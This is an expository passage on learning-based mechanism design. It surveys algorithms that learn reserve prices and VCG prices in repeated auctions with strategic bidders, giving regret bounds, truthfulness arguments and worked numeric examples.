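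The more impatient a buyer is, the sooner she stops refusing purchases to bring the price down. In Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm, the seller starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after every refusal. Suppose the cut is 1% and the buyer always values the item at 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, she starts buying when the price falls to about 0.82, because she would lose more by waiting another round than the next cut would save her. With a discount factor of 0.99, she holds out until the price is about 0.45. If the seller sets the size of the cut based on T, the seller's regret is at most of order T_γ·√T.

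Later algorithms have much lower regret when the buyer's value never changes. Drutsa's *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) describes algorithms whose regret over T rounds is of order log log T, the slowest growth possible. For a million rounds, log log T is less than 3.

If values vary from round to round, the seller has to keep sampling. Amin and colleagues divide time into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller tries every price on her list a fixed number of times, then uses the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie once the trials are over, because the seller ignores the buyer's decisions after that when she sets prices. A lie during the trials costs the buyer money immediately and pays off only later. The seller therefore runs more trials than she needs for accuracy, so that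 an impatient buyer would lose more than they gain by misleading her.

The seller can also choose trial prices at random. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains how this limits the number of lies. A buyer can mislead the seller only by refusing a price below the buyer's value or accepting one above it, and either costs the buyer the difference. If prices are uniform between 0 and 1, the price falls within ε of the buyer's value with probability at most 2ε. In any other trial, a lie costs at least ε. An impatient buyer gains only a limited amount from changing later prices, so only a limited number of these lies can be profitable. With this method, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3).

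### Learning from who wins

These results let values vary at random but assume that their distribution stays the same. Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, allow part of the change to follow features that the seller can see, such as the website, the time of day and what is known about the user. Bidder i's value for the item in round t is

value = ⟨xₜ, βᵢ⟩ + noise

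Here xₜ is a list of d features, βᵢ is a fixed list of weights that only the bidder knows, and ⟨xₜ, βᵢ⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. The noise is an independent random amount that represents everything the seller can't observe. The seller knows xₜ, so once she has learned the weights, she can predict a fall in a bid that comes from a change in the features.

The seller runs a second-price auction in each round with a separate reserve price for every bidder. The highest bidder wins if her bid is above her reserve, and pays the greater of her reserve and the second-highest bid. If a bidder's value for an item is 2 on average, with noise uniform between −1 and 1, the seller's best reserve for her is 1.5. If she can convince the seller that her average is 1, her reserve falls to 1.

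Golrezaei and colleagues limit this manipulation in two ways. First, the seller updates her estimates only at the start of each episode, using only data from the episode before. Each episode lasts twice as long as the previous one, so bidders wait longer each time to benefit from a lie. Second, the seller learns from who won and ignores how much the winner bid. Suppose a bidder's value is 2.4, her reserve is 1.5 and nobody else bids more than 1. She wins at a price of 1.5 whether she bids 2.4 or 1.8, and the seller records the same result. To mislead the seller, she would have to bid less than 1.5 and lose the item, along with the 0.9 she would have gained from winning it.

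The seller then chooses the weights that make the recorded wins and losses most likely, which requires her to know the distribution of the noise. If she knows it, her regret grows only as about log² T. The part of the regret bound due to strategic bidding is proportional to 1/log²(1/γ), where γ is the bidders' discount factor. That factor is about 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so the bound is still much larger when bidders are patient.

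If the seller knows only the family of the noise distribution, such as normal or uniform, regret grows roughly as √T. If the distribution keeps changing within known limits, she can use a more cautious policy called SCORP (Stable Contextual Robust Pricing), which spends the first part of each episode on experiments, for example 100 rounds out of 1,000. Its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), measured against a seller who knows the weights but must still prepare for the worst noise within the limits.

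### When today's item changes tomorrow's values

Golrezaei and colleagues assume that the features arrive at random, whatever the seller does. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design*, replace them with the public state of an MDP. An auction house that wants to sell an ancient Chinese artefact, for instance, may first auction a few related pieces to raise bidders' expectations. At each of the H steps in an episode, the seller chooses which item to offer and a reserve price for each bidder. A bidder's value is

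value = 1 + μ(state, item) + noise

where μ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is between −1 and 1. Both μ and the probabilities of moving to each next state are linear in a known list of features, but the seller doesn't know the coefficients. She tries to maximise revenue over K episodes.

The next state depends on the current state and on which item the seller offers, not on the price or who wins. This excludes the shoe brand from the opening example, whose value rises only if it wins the slot. Bids also can't affect the state directly, so a bidder's reason to lie is to influence the seller's later policy.

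Doubling the length of each episode no longer works as a schedule for updates. When features arrive at random, a longer episode provides more information about all of them, but here what the seller learns depends on which items she offers, and she can't tell in advance how long learning will take. Ai and colleagues therefore have her update when the data have halved the estimated variance of some combination of features. This keeps the number of updates small, of order H·log K. But an update might come soon after a lie, so even an impatient bidder could profit from lying.

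They solve this with buffer periods. When the data call for an update, the seller keeps her old policy for another

3·log K / log(1/γ)

episodes. With 10,000 episodes and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 262 episodes. By then, a bidder's gains are worth only 1/K³, or one trillionth, of what they would have been worth immediately.

The seller also makes lying slightly risky. At each step, with probability 1/(HK), she offers a random item to one random bidder at a random price between 0 and 3. Suppose one of N bidders misstates her value by Δ. A random price falls between her value and her bid with probability Δ/3, in which case she loses Δ/2 on average. Her expected loss from the random offers is therefore at least

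1/(HK) × 1/N × Δ/3 × Δ/2 = Δ²/(6NHK)

The most she can gain from a later change of policy is 3H/(K³(1 − γ)). The lie can pay only if this gain is at least as large as the loss, so

Δ ≤ 3H·√(2N) / (K·√(1 − γ))

Outside the buffer periods, lies are no larger than Δ, which is at most about 0.004 with two bidders, two steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a discount factor of 0.9. The buffer periods make up a small enough share of a long run that lies told during them have little effect. As in the model of Golrezaei and colleagues, the seller learns mainly from who wins, and a lie of 0.004 rarely changes who wins.

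The seller makes only one random offer on average in the whole run, so the guarantee depends on bidders responding to tiny incentives. In the same example, a bidder who bids 0.5 too low loses only about a millionth per step from the random offers, although she may also lose ordinary auctions she wanted to win. The seller has to know the discount factor, or an upper limit on it, to make the buffers long enough. The proof accounts only for what a bidder gains by changing the seller's policy. It doesn't cover bidders who react to each other's past bids, for example by agreeing to keep prices low.

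If the seller knows the noise distribution, regret is at most of order H^(5/2)·√K, ignoring logarithms. Nearly all of this comes from learning the environment, since the buffers, random offers and remaining lies add terms that grow no faster than powers of log K. No algorithm can improve on the √K growth rate in general, because the seller must learn which items to offer as well as how to price them.

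If the seller doesn't know the noise distribution, she can't work out how likely a bidder of a given type was to win. Random prices would solve this. If prices are uniform between 0 and 3, a bidder whose average value is 1.8 accepts 60% of the time, whatever the noise distribution. But real offers at random prices lose revenue, so Ai and colleagues instead have the seller check whether the bids she has already received would have beaten randomly chosen imaginary prices. She learns the average values from these comparisons and the noise distribution from the remaining variation in the bids. Small lies rarely change the outcome of these imaginary sales. Regret rises only to order H³·√K, provided that the noise distribution is smooth, gives every part of its range some minimum probability, and belongs to a family that is not too complex.

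| Policy | What drives average values | What the seller knows about the noise | Regret grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Features that arrive at random | Its distribution | log² T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Features that arrive at random | Its general family | √T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues (SCORP) | Features that arrive at random | Limits within which it changes | T^(2/3), against a cautious benchmark |
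| Ai and colleagues | A state that depends on past items | Its distribution | H^(5/2)·√K |
| Ai and colleagues | A state that depends on past items | That it is fixed and smooth | H³·√K |

### The simulated auctions

Ai and colleagues call their algorithm CLUB and compare it with SCORP and with NPAC-S, a 2023 method by Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang. Each simulation runs for 10,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9 and noise that is uniform but unknown to the seller. The table gives the average regret over 30 runs. Lyu also reports these results in his dissertation.

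| Setting | CLUB | SCORP | NPAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per episode, random features | 106.62 | 178.96 | 99.69 |
| Two steps per episode, the item changes the next state | 203.07 | not run | 756.31 |

With one step, CLUB has the lowest regret in 15 runs, NPAC-S in 14 and SCORP in one. But CLUB's regret varies much more than SCORP's, ranging from about 16 to 367 compared with 160 to 230, and it is higher than SCORP's in six of the 30 runs. With two steps, CLUB has lower regret than NPAC-S in every run. Much of this advantage probably comes from planning, because NPAC-S has no rule for choosing items and the simulation makes it choose at random. With noise from a truncated normal distribution, CLUB has the lowest average regret, at 164 with one step and 266 with two.

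The simulations provide little evidence about strategic behaviour. There is only one bidder, so the auction amounts to a posted price. She bids at random during buffer periods and otherwise bids her value plus a random error no larger than the theorem allows, rather than looking for profitable lies. For one step and one bidder, this error is about 0.001, while the simulation restricts bids to multiples of 0.01. SCORP faces a completely honest bidder, which should help it. The results therefore show how well the seller learns if bidders behave as the theorem predicts, but they don't test whether real bidders would.

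### Predicting bids instead of values

A seller can also set prices without trying to learn bidders' values. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions*, worked with the search engine Baidu to learn reserve prices from records of real bidding. The auctions resemble the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser on the results page pays roughly the next-highest bid. Honest bidding is not always optimal in this format, even on a single day.

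Shen and colleagues first train a model to predict bids from each advertiser's recent results and the information that the search engine discloses to advertisers. They then treat the market as an MDP, in which today's reserve prices affect tomorrow's bids, and use reinforcement learning to choose reserves that earn the most over time. In simulations, the learned reserves earn more than the search engine's existing fixed reserves and several other dynamic strategies. The published version, *Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, reports the same advantage.

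The method avoids the identification problem because the seller only has to predict bids. If an advertiser always bids half its value, the seller can choose prices using only a model that predicts the bids correctly, as long as the advertiser keeps bidding that way. Theorists have to assume that bidders are rational and know a good deal about each other, whereas this model can also capture habits and mistakes.

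Bidding records show how advertisers bid under the old pricing rules. Suppose advertisers bid 10 while the reserve stays at 4, because their bids have no effect on later reserves. A seller who trains a model on these bids might raise the reserve to 9. Once advertisers notice that high bids lead to high reserves, some may cut their bids to 5, and the seller could not have predicted this from the old data. Retraining the model on new bids would help, but it would also give advertisers another chance to influence it.

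Shen and colleagues do not prove that honest bidding is optimal under their reserve prices, or bound how much an advertiser could gain by misleading the algorithm. Their revenue gains come from simulations, which do not show how advertisers would respond if the search engine adopted the new prices. Deng has developed statistical tests of whether a repeated auction makes honest bidding optimal, and measures of how far it falls short. An exchange or an advertiser could use them to check a running auction for incentives to bid dishonestly.

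## How fast can VCG prices be learned by repeated interaction?

Pricing is simpler when the seller can observe what drives the agents' values. If the platform from the opening example can tell whether the shoe brand is known or unknown, it can ask the brand for its two fixed values once, before the first episode, and treat the problem as a one-shot auction in which firms bid for policies.

The result is the Markov VCG mechanism, which a seller can compute directly if she knows how the market responds to her actions. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu and colleagues study how much she loses if she has to learn the mechanism over many episodes.

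### Whole policies as outcomes

Let Vᵢ(π) be the total reward that agent i can expect per episode under policy π, and V₋ᵢ(π) the total that everyone else can expect, including the seller. The seller collects the agents' reward functions, chooses the policy π* with the highest total value according to these reports, and charges agent i

pᵢ = [highest V₋ᵢ(π) under any policy] − V₋ᵢ(π*)

This is the most the others could have without her, minus what they get under the chosen policy. Her utility is then

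Vᵢ(π*) − pᵢ = [Vᵢ(π*) + V₋ᵢ(π*)] − [highest V₋ᵢ(π) under any policy]

The mechanism is truthful for the same reason as the one-day auction. Agent i can't change the last bracket. If she reports truthfully, the seller maximises the first bracket, which contains her true rewards and the others' reported ones.

It is also individually rational if rewards are never negative. The policy that is best for the others without agent i is still available when she takes part, and it gives her at least zero, so the first bracket is at least as large as the last one. The outcome is efficient because the seller maximises true total value when all reports are true.

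None of this depends on whether the others are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. In the two-item example, bidder 2 foolishly planned to punish bidder 1 for winning. That is impossible here because everyone reports before anything happens. The dynamic pivot mechanism can't rule out such plans, because agents whose types change privately must report again in every period.

In the two-day example, the efficient policy gives the first slot to the shoe brand and the second to whichever firm values it most, for an expected total of 21. The Markov VCG prices per episode are:

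| Firm | Own expected value | Best for the others without it | Others' value under the chosen policy | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe brand | 16 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Hotel | 5 | 19.5 | 16 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Bakery | 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Without the brand, the hotel would get both slots, which are worth 20 to it. Without the hotel, the brand would get both, which are worth 7 + ½·18 + ½·7 = 19.5 to it. Each price is fixed for the episode, so a firm is guaranteed to gain only on average. If the brand's campaign fails, the brand gets a value of 7 but still pays 15.

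### Prices that depend on unused policies

The prices of 15 and 3.5 depend on two policies that the platform never carries out, one that gives the hotel both slots and one that gives the brand both. Lyu and colleagues call these counterfactual policies "fictitious". They are the main obstacle to learning VCG prices, because a seller who gradually settles on the best policy stops collecting data about the others.

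Suppose the platform knows everything except the hotel's value for the first slot. It can observe this value only by giving the hotel that slot, after which the hotel reports its reward for the day with a random error of about 1. Starting with the brand is efficient if the hotel's value is below 11. The value is actually 10, so a few dozen trials should be enough to show that the brand belongs first. An ordinary learning algorithm would then almost never give the hotel the first slot.

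After 25 trials, the platform's estimate is typically off by about 0.2. This error is too small to change the allocation, so it doesn't affect total welfare, but it shifts the brand's price by the same amount. If the platform keeps using the estimate for a million episodes, the brand overpays or underpays by about 200,000 in total.

More trials would make the price more accurate, but each one requires the seller to give the hotel a slot that should go to the brand, which reduces total value by 1.

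### Learning prices when there is no state

The simplest version of this problem has no state, so today's allocation doesn't affect tomorrow. Learning theorists call it a bandit problem, in which the seller picks an option each round and learns only about that option. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies VCG prices in this setting. One of its examples is a cloud provider that offers different levels of service. Customers don't know in advance what each level is worth to them, but after using one they can report how much they gained.

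Kandasamy and colleagues judge an algorithm by what they call VCG regret, the largest of three quantities:

- n times the welfare regret, where n is the number of agents;
- the sum of the agents' regrets;
- the seller's regret.

An algorithm does well only if the total value, the agents' payoffs and the seller's revenue all approach what they would be under the true VCG mechanism. The shortfall in total value is multiplied by n to put it on the same scale as the other two, since the seller sets n prices and makes an error in each.

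Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, alternates between free and paid rounds. The seller begins the q-th cycle with L free rounds, where L is the number needed to give every agent every allocation once. She then charges for about (5/6)·L·√q rounds, in which she chooses the outcome with the highest estimated total value and computes prices from her estimates.

With ten advertisers and one slot, L is 10. The first cycle has 10 free rounds and 8 paid ones, and the hundredth has 10 free rounds and 83 paid ones. Of the first million rounds, about 31,000, or 3%, are free. In general, the number of free rounds grows as L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the VCG regret is at most of order n²·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

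The seller can base her estimates on the free rounds alone (explore-then-commit) or on all rounds. Kandasamy and colleagues compare the two in a simulation with one item, 3,000 rounds and ten agents whose average values range from 0.2 to 0.9. Using all rounds does better for welfare, the seller and the agents. The nine agents who should never win have negative regret, because they get the item in the free rounds and would get nothing under the true VCG mechanism.

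### Why the loss grows as T^(2/3)

Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth rate. Their proof uses two markets that have the same best outcome but different prices.

Suppose two customers share a computing cluster, which is worth 0.5 to each of them per round. If one had the cluster to herself, it would be worth either 0.5 or 0.51 to her, and the seller doesn't know which. Sharing is efficient in both cases, since the total value is 1. But each customer's VCG price is what the other loses by sharing, which is either 0 or 0.01.

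The seller can find out which market she is in only by giving one customer the whole cluster, which lowers total value by about 0.5 each time. If reported rewards have random errors of about 1, she needs around 1/0.01² = 10,000 of these trials to detect a difference of 0.01, and together they lower total value by about 5,000. If she doesn't run them, she has to guess the price. Even if she charges 0.005 as a compromise, she is wrong by 0.005 per customer in every round. Over a million rounds, the errors for the two customers add up to 10,000, which either she or the customers lose.

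A larger difference would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would matter less. If the difference is δ, detecting it costs on the order of 1/δ² and ignoring it costs on the order of δT. The two are equal when δ = T^(−1/3), and the loss is then of order T^(2/3). For n agents, the exact statement is that when T is at least 128n, some problem has an expected VCG regret of at least

(1/50)·(n − 1)^(4/3)·T^(2/3)

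The customers in this proof are honest, so the bound comes entirely from having to estimate prices. Earlier work found the same rate for a different reason. In a model of online advertising where the platform can see clicks, Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2014 that any deterministic mechanism that is always truthful has a welfare regret of order T^(2/3). In 2015 they lowered this to √T with a randomised mechanism that is truthful on average. Both results concern only welfare. The seller of the cluster could also have a low welfare regret, because a few trials would show that sharing the cluster is much better than giving one customer everything.

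Prices can sometimes be learned faster than this. Ai and colleagues study a seller who learns reserve prices for a sequence of second-price auctions, and her revenue regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. She sees what a reserve price earns whenever she uses it. Apart from the reserve price, the winner's payment depends on rival bids in the same auction, so she never has to estimate the value of a policy without one of the bidders.

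### Exploring without a reward

A seller who faces an MDP can't try every option in turn, as VCG-Learn does. Suppose the platform's episode lasts ten days, with three firms and a brand that is either known or unknown. A policy assigns a firm to the first day and to each of the two possible states on each of the other nine days, so there are 3^19 policies, more than a billion.

All of these policies are built from the same 57 cases, since there are 19 pairs of day and state and three firms to choose from in each. If the seller knows the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state in all 57 cases, she can calculate the value of any policy, including those she has never run. So she must collect enough data about every case that a policy could reach.

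Choosing firms at random may not achieve this. If the brand becomes known only after it wins nine days in a row, a seller who picks one of three firms at random each day will see this about once in 20,000 episodes. So she has to plan how to reach the states she knows least about.

Lyu and colleagues also allow for problems with too many states to list. They assume a linear MDP, in which, as in the auctions of Ai and colleagues, expected rewards and the probabilities of each next state are weighted sums of d known features, with unknown weights. By learning about one state, the seller therefore also learns about other states with similar features. The ordinary model with a table of states is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so that d is the number of pairs.

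In the first E episodes, the seller charges nothing and explores. She ignores the agents' rewards when she chooses her actions and instead pursues an artificial reward that measures her own uncertainty. For a state and action with feature list φ, it is proportional to

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is a matrix that adds up φφᵀ over all past visits, plus a small constant term that makes it invertible. If each pair of state and action has its own feature, this is roughly 1/√N after N visits. A pair that the seller has visited 100 times is therefore worth a tenth as much as one she has visited once.

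Before each exploration episode, the seller computes the policy with the highest total artificial reward, taking into account how to reach the states she is uncertain about. She then runs it, records what happens and recalculates her uncertainty. This is called reward-free exploration because the rewards that agents report, which the seller still records, don't affect which states she explores. The data are therefore just as useful for a policy that leaves out the hotel as for one that includes it.

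### From data to prices

After exploration, the seller uses the data to compute a policy and prices in four steps:

1. **Plan for everyone.** She finds the policy with the highest estimated total value.
2. **Plan without each agent.** She removes agent i's rewards and plans again. The value of the resulting policy is F₋ᵢ, her estimate of the most the others could have.
3. **Evaluate the chosen policy.** She estimates how much the others get under the policy from the first step. This is G₋ᵢ.
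4. **Charge the difference.** Agent i pays F₋ᵢ − G₋ᵢ.

The planning works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, the seller finds the feature weights that best predict the sum of that step's reward and her estimate of the next state's value. She then adds or subtracts a margin for uncertainty, keeps the result within the range of possible values, and chooses the action with the highest result. To evaluate a policy, she does the same calculation but follows that policy instead of choosing the best action. With ten agents, she must solve eleven planning problems and do ten evaluations.

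When she plans for everyone, she always adds the margin, which makes the estimate optimistic. For F₋ᵢ and G₋ᵢ she may add or subtract it, and her choice determines whether she or the agents bear most of the loss from uncertain prices.

As in the bandit problem, the seller can stop collecting data after the exploration phase or keep collecting it in new episodes. The method relies on the market returning to the same starting state, which lets her plan each exploration episode afresh.

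### How long to explore

The rate follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose each exploration episode costs 1 and, after E of them, the seller's errors cost 1/√E in every later episode. Over T episodes, she loses about

E + T/√E

With a million episodes, the totals are:

| Exploration episodes | Cost of exploring | Cost of later errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | about 32,600 |
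| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 2,800 | about 102,800 |

The two losses are equal when E = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 here. Their total is smallest at about 6,300 episodes, where it is 18,900, only slightly less than at 10,000 episodes. A seller who cared only about welfare could hope to lose on the order of √T, or 1,000, about a twentieth as much.

If the seller keeps learning after the exploration phase, she can choose a better policy, and the part of the welfare regret that comes from later errors grows only as √T. But the part that comes from exploration still grows as T^(2/3). If she skips exploration, the proof still gives a welfare regret of order √T, but it no longer bounds the errors in her prices.

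### The bounds and the gap between them

The full bound also depends on the number of steps H, the number of features d and the number of agents n. Let R be the seller's own highest possible reward per step, where each agent's is at most 1. An exploration episode can cost at most H·(n + R) in welfare. Afterwards, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about (n + R)·√(d³H⁶/E) per episode. Lyu and colleagues choose

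E = d·H^(4/3)·T^(2/3)

which makes both parts of the welfare regret of order (n + R)·d·H^(7/3)·T^(2/3). Here and below, the formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The dependence on d is linear because the seller explores for longer when there are more features. If she set E to T^(2/3) whatever the value of d, the second part would grow as d^(3/2).

For the largest of the three scaled regrets, the upper bound is of order

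n·(n + R)·d·H^(7/3)·T^(2/3)

The theorem applies only if exploration ends before the T episodes are over, which requires T to be larger than d³H⁴. With ten features and ten steps, this is 10 million episodes. Including the omitted logarithm raises it to about 330 million if there are ten agents and the seller wants the bounds to hold with 95% probability. An advertising exchange might run that many auctions, but a platform with one episode a week would not. The seller can explore for less time, but the guarantee is then weaker.

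In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues again report that the T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable. Their lower bound is of order

n^(4/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3) + n·(n + R)·d·√(HT)

The first term comes from the difficulty of learning prices. Its exponents can be derived by extending the cluster example to n customers, with the seller's first action fixing the allocation for the whole episode. If she leaves one customer out, she loses about H/2 in value and gets about H observations of a possible difference δ from each of the other n − 1. She therefore needs about 1/(nHδ²) such episodes to detect the difference, and their total loss, scaled by n, is about 1/δ². If she doesn't detect it, each of the n prices is wrong by about nHδ per episode, so the errors add up to about n²HδT over T episodes. The two totals are equal when δ³ = 1/(n²HT), which gives a loss of n^(4/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3).

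The second term reflects the usual difficulty of finding a good policy in a linear MDP. It is the only term that contains d, and it matters less as T grows.

The upper and lower bounds therefore match in their dependence on T but not in their dependence on the size of the problem. If R is small compared with n, the leading terms differ by a factor of n^(2/3)·d·H^(5/3), which is about 2,000 with ten agents, ten features and ten steps. Lyu and colleagues leave open which bound is closer to the truth. A better algorithm might need far less exploration, or a harder example might show that the larger regret is unavoidable.

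### What approximate truthfulness promises

Agents who submit their reward functions before the first episode can lie only once. An agent who doesn't know her values in advance has to report what she gained after each allocation, and she can lie in any of these reports. The exact proof of truthfulness no longer applies, because the seller now chooses policies and prices using estimates.

Kandasamy and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. A mechanism is asymptotically truthful if, whatever the other agents do, the total expected gain from lying grows more slowly than T. The total can then grow without limit, but the average gain per round goes to zero. Lyu and colleagues bound the total gain at order (n + R)·d·H^(7/3)·T^(2/3). If every factor except T^(2/3) is set to one, the bound is 10,000 over a million episodes, or 0.01 per episode.

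With the actual constants, such a guarantee can take very many rounds to become meaningful. Kandasamy and colleagues give an explicit bound for explore-then-commit. For ten advertisers, one slot and random errors of about 1, it limits the average gain from lying to 0.82 per round over a million rounds and about 0.1 over a billion. The slot is worth at most 1, so the million-round limit rules out almost nothing. The true gains may be much smaller, since the proof gives only an upper bound.

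Both papers assume that all reports are honest when they bound regret. They argue that agents are likely to be honest if lying gains them almost nothing, especially if they don't know their own values. But lies that gain an agent little can still do a lot of harm. Lyu and colleagues give the extreme case in which the seller has no rewards of her own and every agent reports 1 minus her true reward, so the seller chooses the policy with the lowest total value.

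An agent can also lie without losing anything. Suppose the bakery values each slot at 4 but reports 9. In the two-day example, the efficient policy stays the same, and the bakery still gets nothing and pays nothing. But the most value the others could get without the hotel rises from 19.5 to 20.5, so the hotel pays 4.5 instead of 3.5. The lie doesn't change the bakery's own outcome, so the bakery has no reason to lie unless it wants the hotel to pay more, and in that case the mechanism doesn't deter it. VCG mechanisms in general have this problem, and better estimates would not fix it.

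### Lying early or adaptively

An agent can gain the most by lying early, when the seller's estimates are poor. In VCG-Learn with explore-then-commit, the average of an agent's reports for an allocation acts as her bid for it. Her best bid is her true value, so she gains the most from a lie that corrects the error in the seller's estimate.

Suppose a slot is worth 0.60 to a firm and, by the seller's estimate, 0.55 to its only rival. After 100 free trials, the average of the firm's honest reports might be 0.50 by bad luck. The rival then wins, and the firm misses a gain of 0.05 per round. If the firm had known its true value, it could have exaggerated its reports and won. Misreporting can never gain it more than the error in its own average, which is about 1 after the first trial, 0.1 after a hundred cycles and less than 0.02 by the millionth round. A firm that doesn't know its value can't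 tell whether to exaggerate or understate, while a firm that does can submit that value as a bid at the start, which makes truthful reporting exactly optimal under explore-then-commit.

This argument covers lies that react to past prices and allocations, because it doesn't depend on how the firm arrived at its average. The theorem of Kandasamy and colleagues allows any strategy, including adaptive ones.

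The guarantee is weaker if the seller also learns from the paid rounds, because an agent's reports then influence which allocations she tries and so how much she learns about the agent's rivals. Suppose she charges a winner the lowest value for a rival that is consistent with the data. The winner then pays less when she knows less about the rival, so he might exaggerate to stop her from trying the rival. The free trials limit this, since the rival receives every allocation in each cycle whatever the winner reports. Even so, the bound on the gain from lying is about n times as large, and it holds only if the other agents' reports for each allocation always come from the same distribution. That excludes rivals who adjust their reports in response to earlier rounds.

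The guarantee of Lyu and colleagues is also narrower because their proof only compares reporting true rewards with reporting according to a fixed false reward function, such as always claiming to have gained 2 less than the true amount. It doesn't cover a brand that reports honestly for a thousand episodes and then changes its reports in response to the prices it has paid.

With explore-then-commit, such a brand could lie only during the exploration phase, because the seller ignores all later reports. Lying also wouldn't get it more free slots, since the seller explores the same way whatever agents report. But for the same reason, an agent who plans to leave when exploration ends loses nothing by reporting carelessly, and the seller will base later prices on her reports. If the seller instead keeps learning from every episode, the brand can keep adjusting its lies for as long as it takes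 part, and the theorem does not limit how much it could gain.

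## Can VCG prices be learned from past records alone?

A seller who learns VCG prices by exploring may have to give away thousands of episodes, and some sellers can't experiment at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the similar example of a central bank, which can't test interest rate policies to find the best one. But sellers often have records of past decisions. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy from a fixed set of records, without new trials.

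In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues use it to learn the Markov VCG mechanism, which applies VCG to whole policies. The seller has records of K episodes, which show the state, her action and every agent's reported reward at each of the H steps. She uses these records to compute one policy and a price for each agent.

### What the records have to cover

Records cover only what happened under the old policy. A new policy will take some actions in states where the old one rarely or never took them, so the seller has to guess what they would lead to. This problem is called distribution shift.

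Gaps in the records affect prices more widely than allocations. Suppose the platform in the two-day example has always given the first slot to the shoe brand or the bakery, and the second to whichever firm valued it most. The records then contain plenty of evidence about the efficient policy, which starts with the brand. But the brand's correct price, 20 − 5 = 15, also depends on the best policy without the brand, which gives the hotel both slots, and the hotel never had the first slot in the records. Among the policies in the records, the best one without the brand gives the bakery the first slot and the hotel the second, for a value of 14. A seller who relied on that policy would charge the brand only 14 − 5 = 9.

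With n agents, the seller may need evidence about n + 1 policies: the efficient one and the best counterfactual policy without each agent.

Lyu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C. For a given policy, C is the largest possible value of

(average squared error under the policy) / (average squared error in the records)

over all the errors that the seller's estimates could make. If she estimates every combination of state and action separately, C is at most the largest ratio between how often the policy uses a combination and how often the records contain it. If the efficient policy always gives the brand the first slot and the records do so in 4% of episodes, C can be 25. The error bounds contain √C, so they can be five times as large as with records from the efficient policy itself. If the records never contain a combination that the policy uses, C can be infinite, and the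 bounds then guarantee nothing.

The seller can reduce C by assuming that different cases resemble each other. For example, if she is sure that the hotel values both slots equally, records from the second day are also evidence about the first.

### Choosing a policy from low estimates

Suppose the brand had the first slot in only four recorded episodes, and its name caught on in two of them. Starting with the brand then appears to be worth 21, against 20 for starting with the hotel. If the true chance of success is 0.2, starting with the brand is worth only 18.6. A seller who can explore can be optimistic, because a few more episodes would reveal the mistake. But if she has only records, she should judge each policy by a pessimistic estimate, so that she doesn't choose one because of a few lucky results.

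To evaluate a policy, she looks for a function f that gives the expected total reward from each step onward, for every state and action. The Bellman error of f is the difference between its value at one step and that step's reward plus its value at the next. For the true function, this difference is zero on average, though not in every episode. Starting with the brand yields a total of 25 when the campaign works and 17 when it fails, so it is worth 21 if the chance of success is 1/2. Even a correct estimate of 21 therefore has a mean squared error of 16.

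Lyu and colleagues subtract the smallest mean squared error that any function the seller is considering could achieve, which here is 16. An estimate of 23 has a mean squared error of 20, which leaves 4, the square of its real error. If Eₕ(f) is the result for step h, the pessimistic estimate is the function that minimises

f(start) + λ·[E₁(f) + … + E_H(f)]

The first term is the estimate for the whole episode, which the seller tries to make low. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes departures from the records. She reverses the sign of the first term to get an optimistic estimate.

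Consider a single decision that makes up a share w of the records and has an average reward of m. The minimum is at

f = m − 1/(2λw)

With λ = 5, the estimate is 0.2 below the average if the decision appears in half of the episodes and 10 below if it appears in 1% of them. If it never appears, the estimate is the lowest value the seller considers possible.

This approach comes from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Earlier methods subtracted a separate margin for every state and action, which could make good policies look bad. Xie and colleagues are pessimistic only about the total reward from the starting state.

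The seller then improves the policy by soft policy iteration. She starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, she evaluates the current policy, multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η·f), where f is the action's estimated value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the estimates stay at 21 for the brand and 20 for the hotel, and η is 0.1, the odds in favour of the brand rise by about 10% each round and reach about 150 to 1 after 50 rounds. At the end, she picks one round at random and uses its policy. Running more rounds makes the result more accurate and requires more computing time but no additional data.

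### Which functions should the seller consider?

With many states, the seller can't estimate each case separately. She has to choose a class of functions, such as weighted sums of known features, and the guarantees require that class to meet two conditions.

Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation to the true values of every policy, both for all agents together and with each agent left out. Completeness means that if she uses any function in the class as the value of the next step and calculates the value of the current step from it, the result is also close to some function in the class. Suppose her class contains only straight lines that relate value to how well known the brand is. If tomorrow's value is a straight line but advertising has diminishing returns, today's value is a curve, so the class is not complete.

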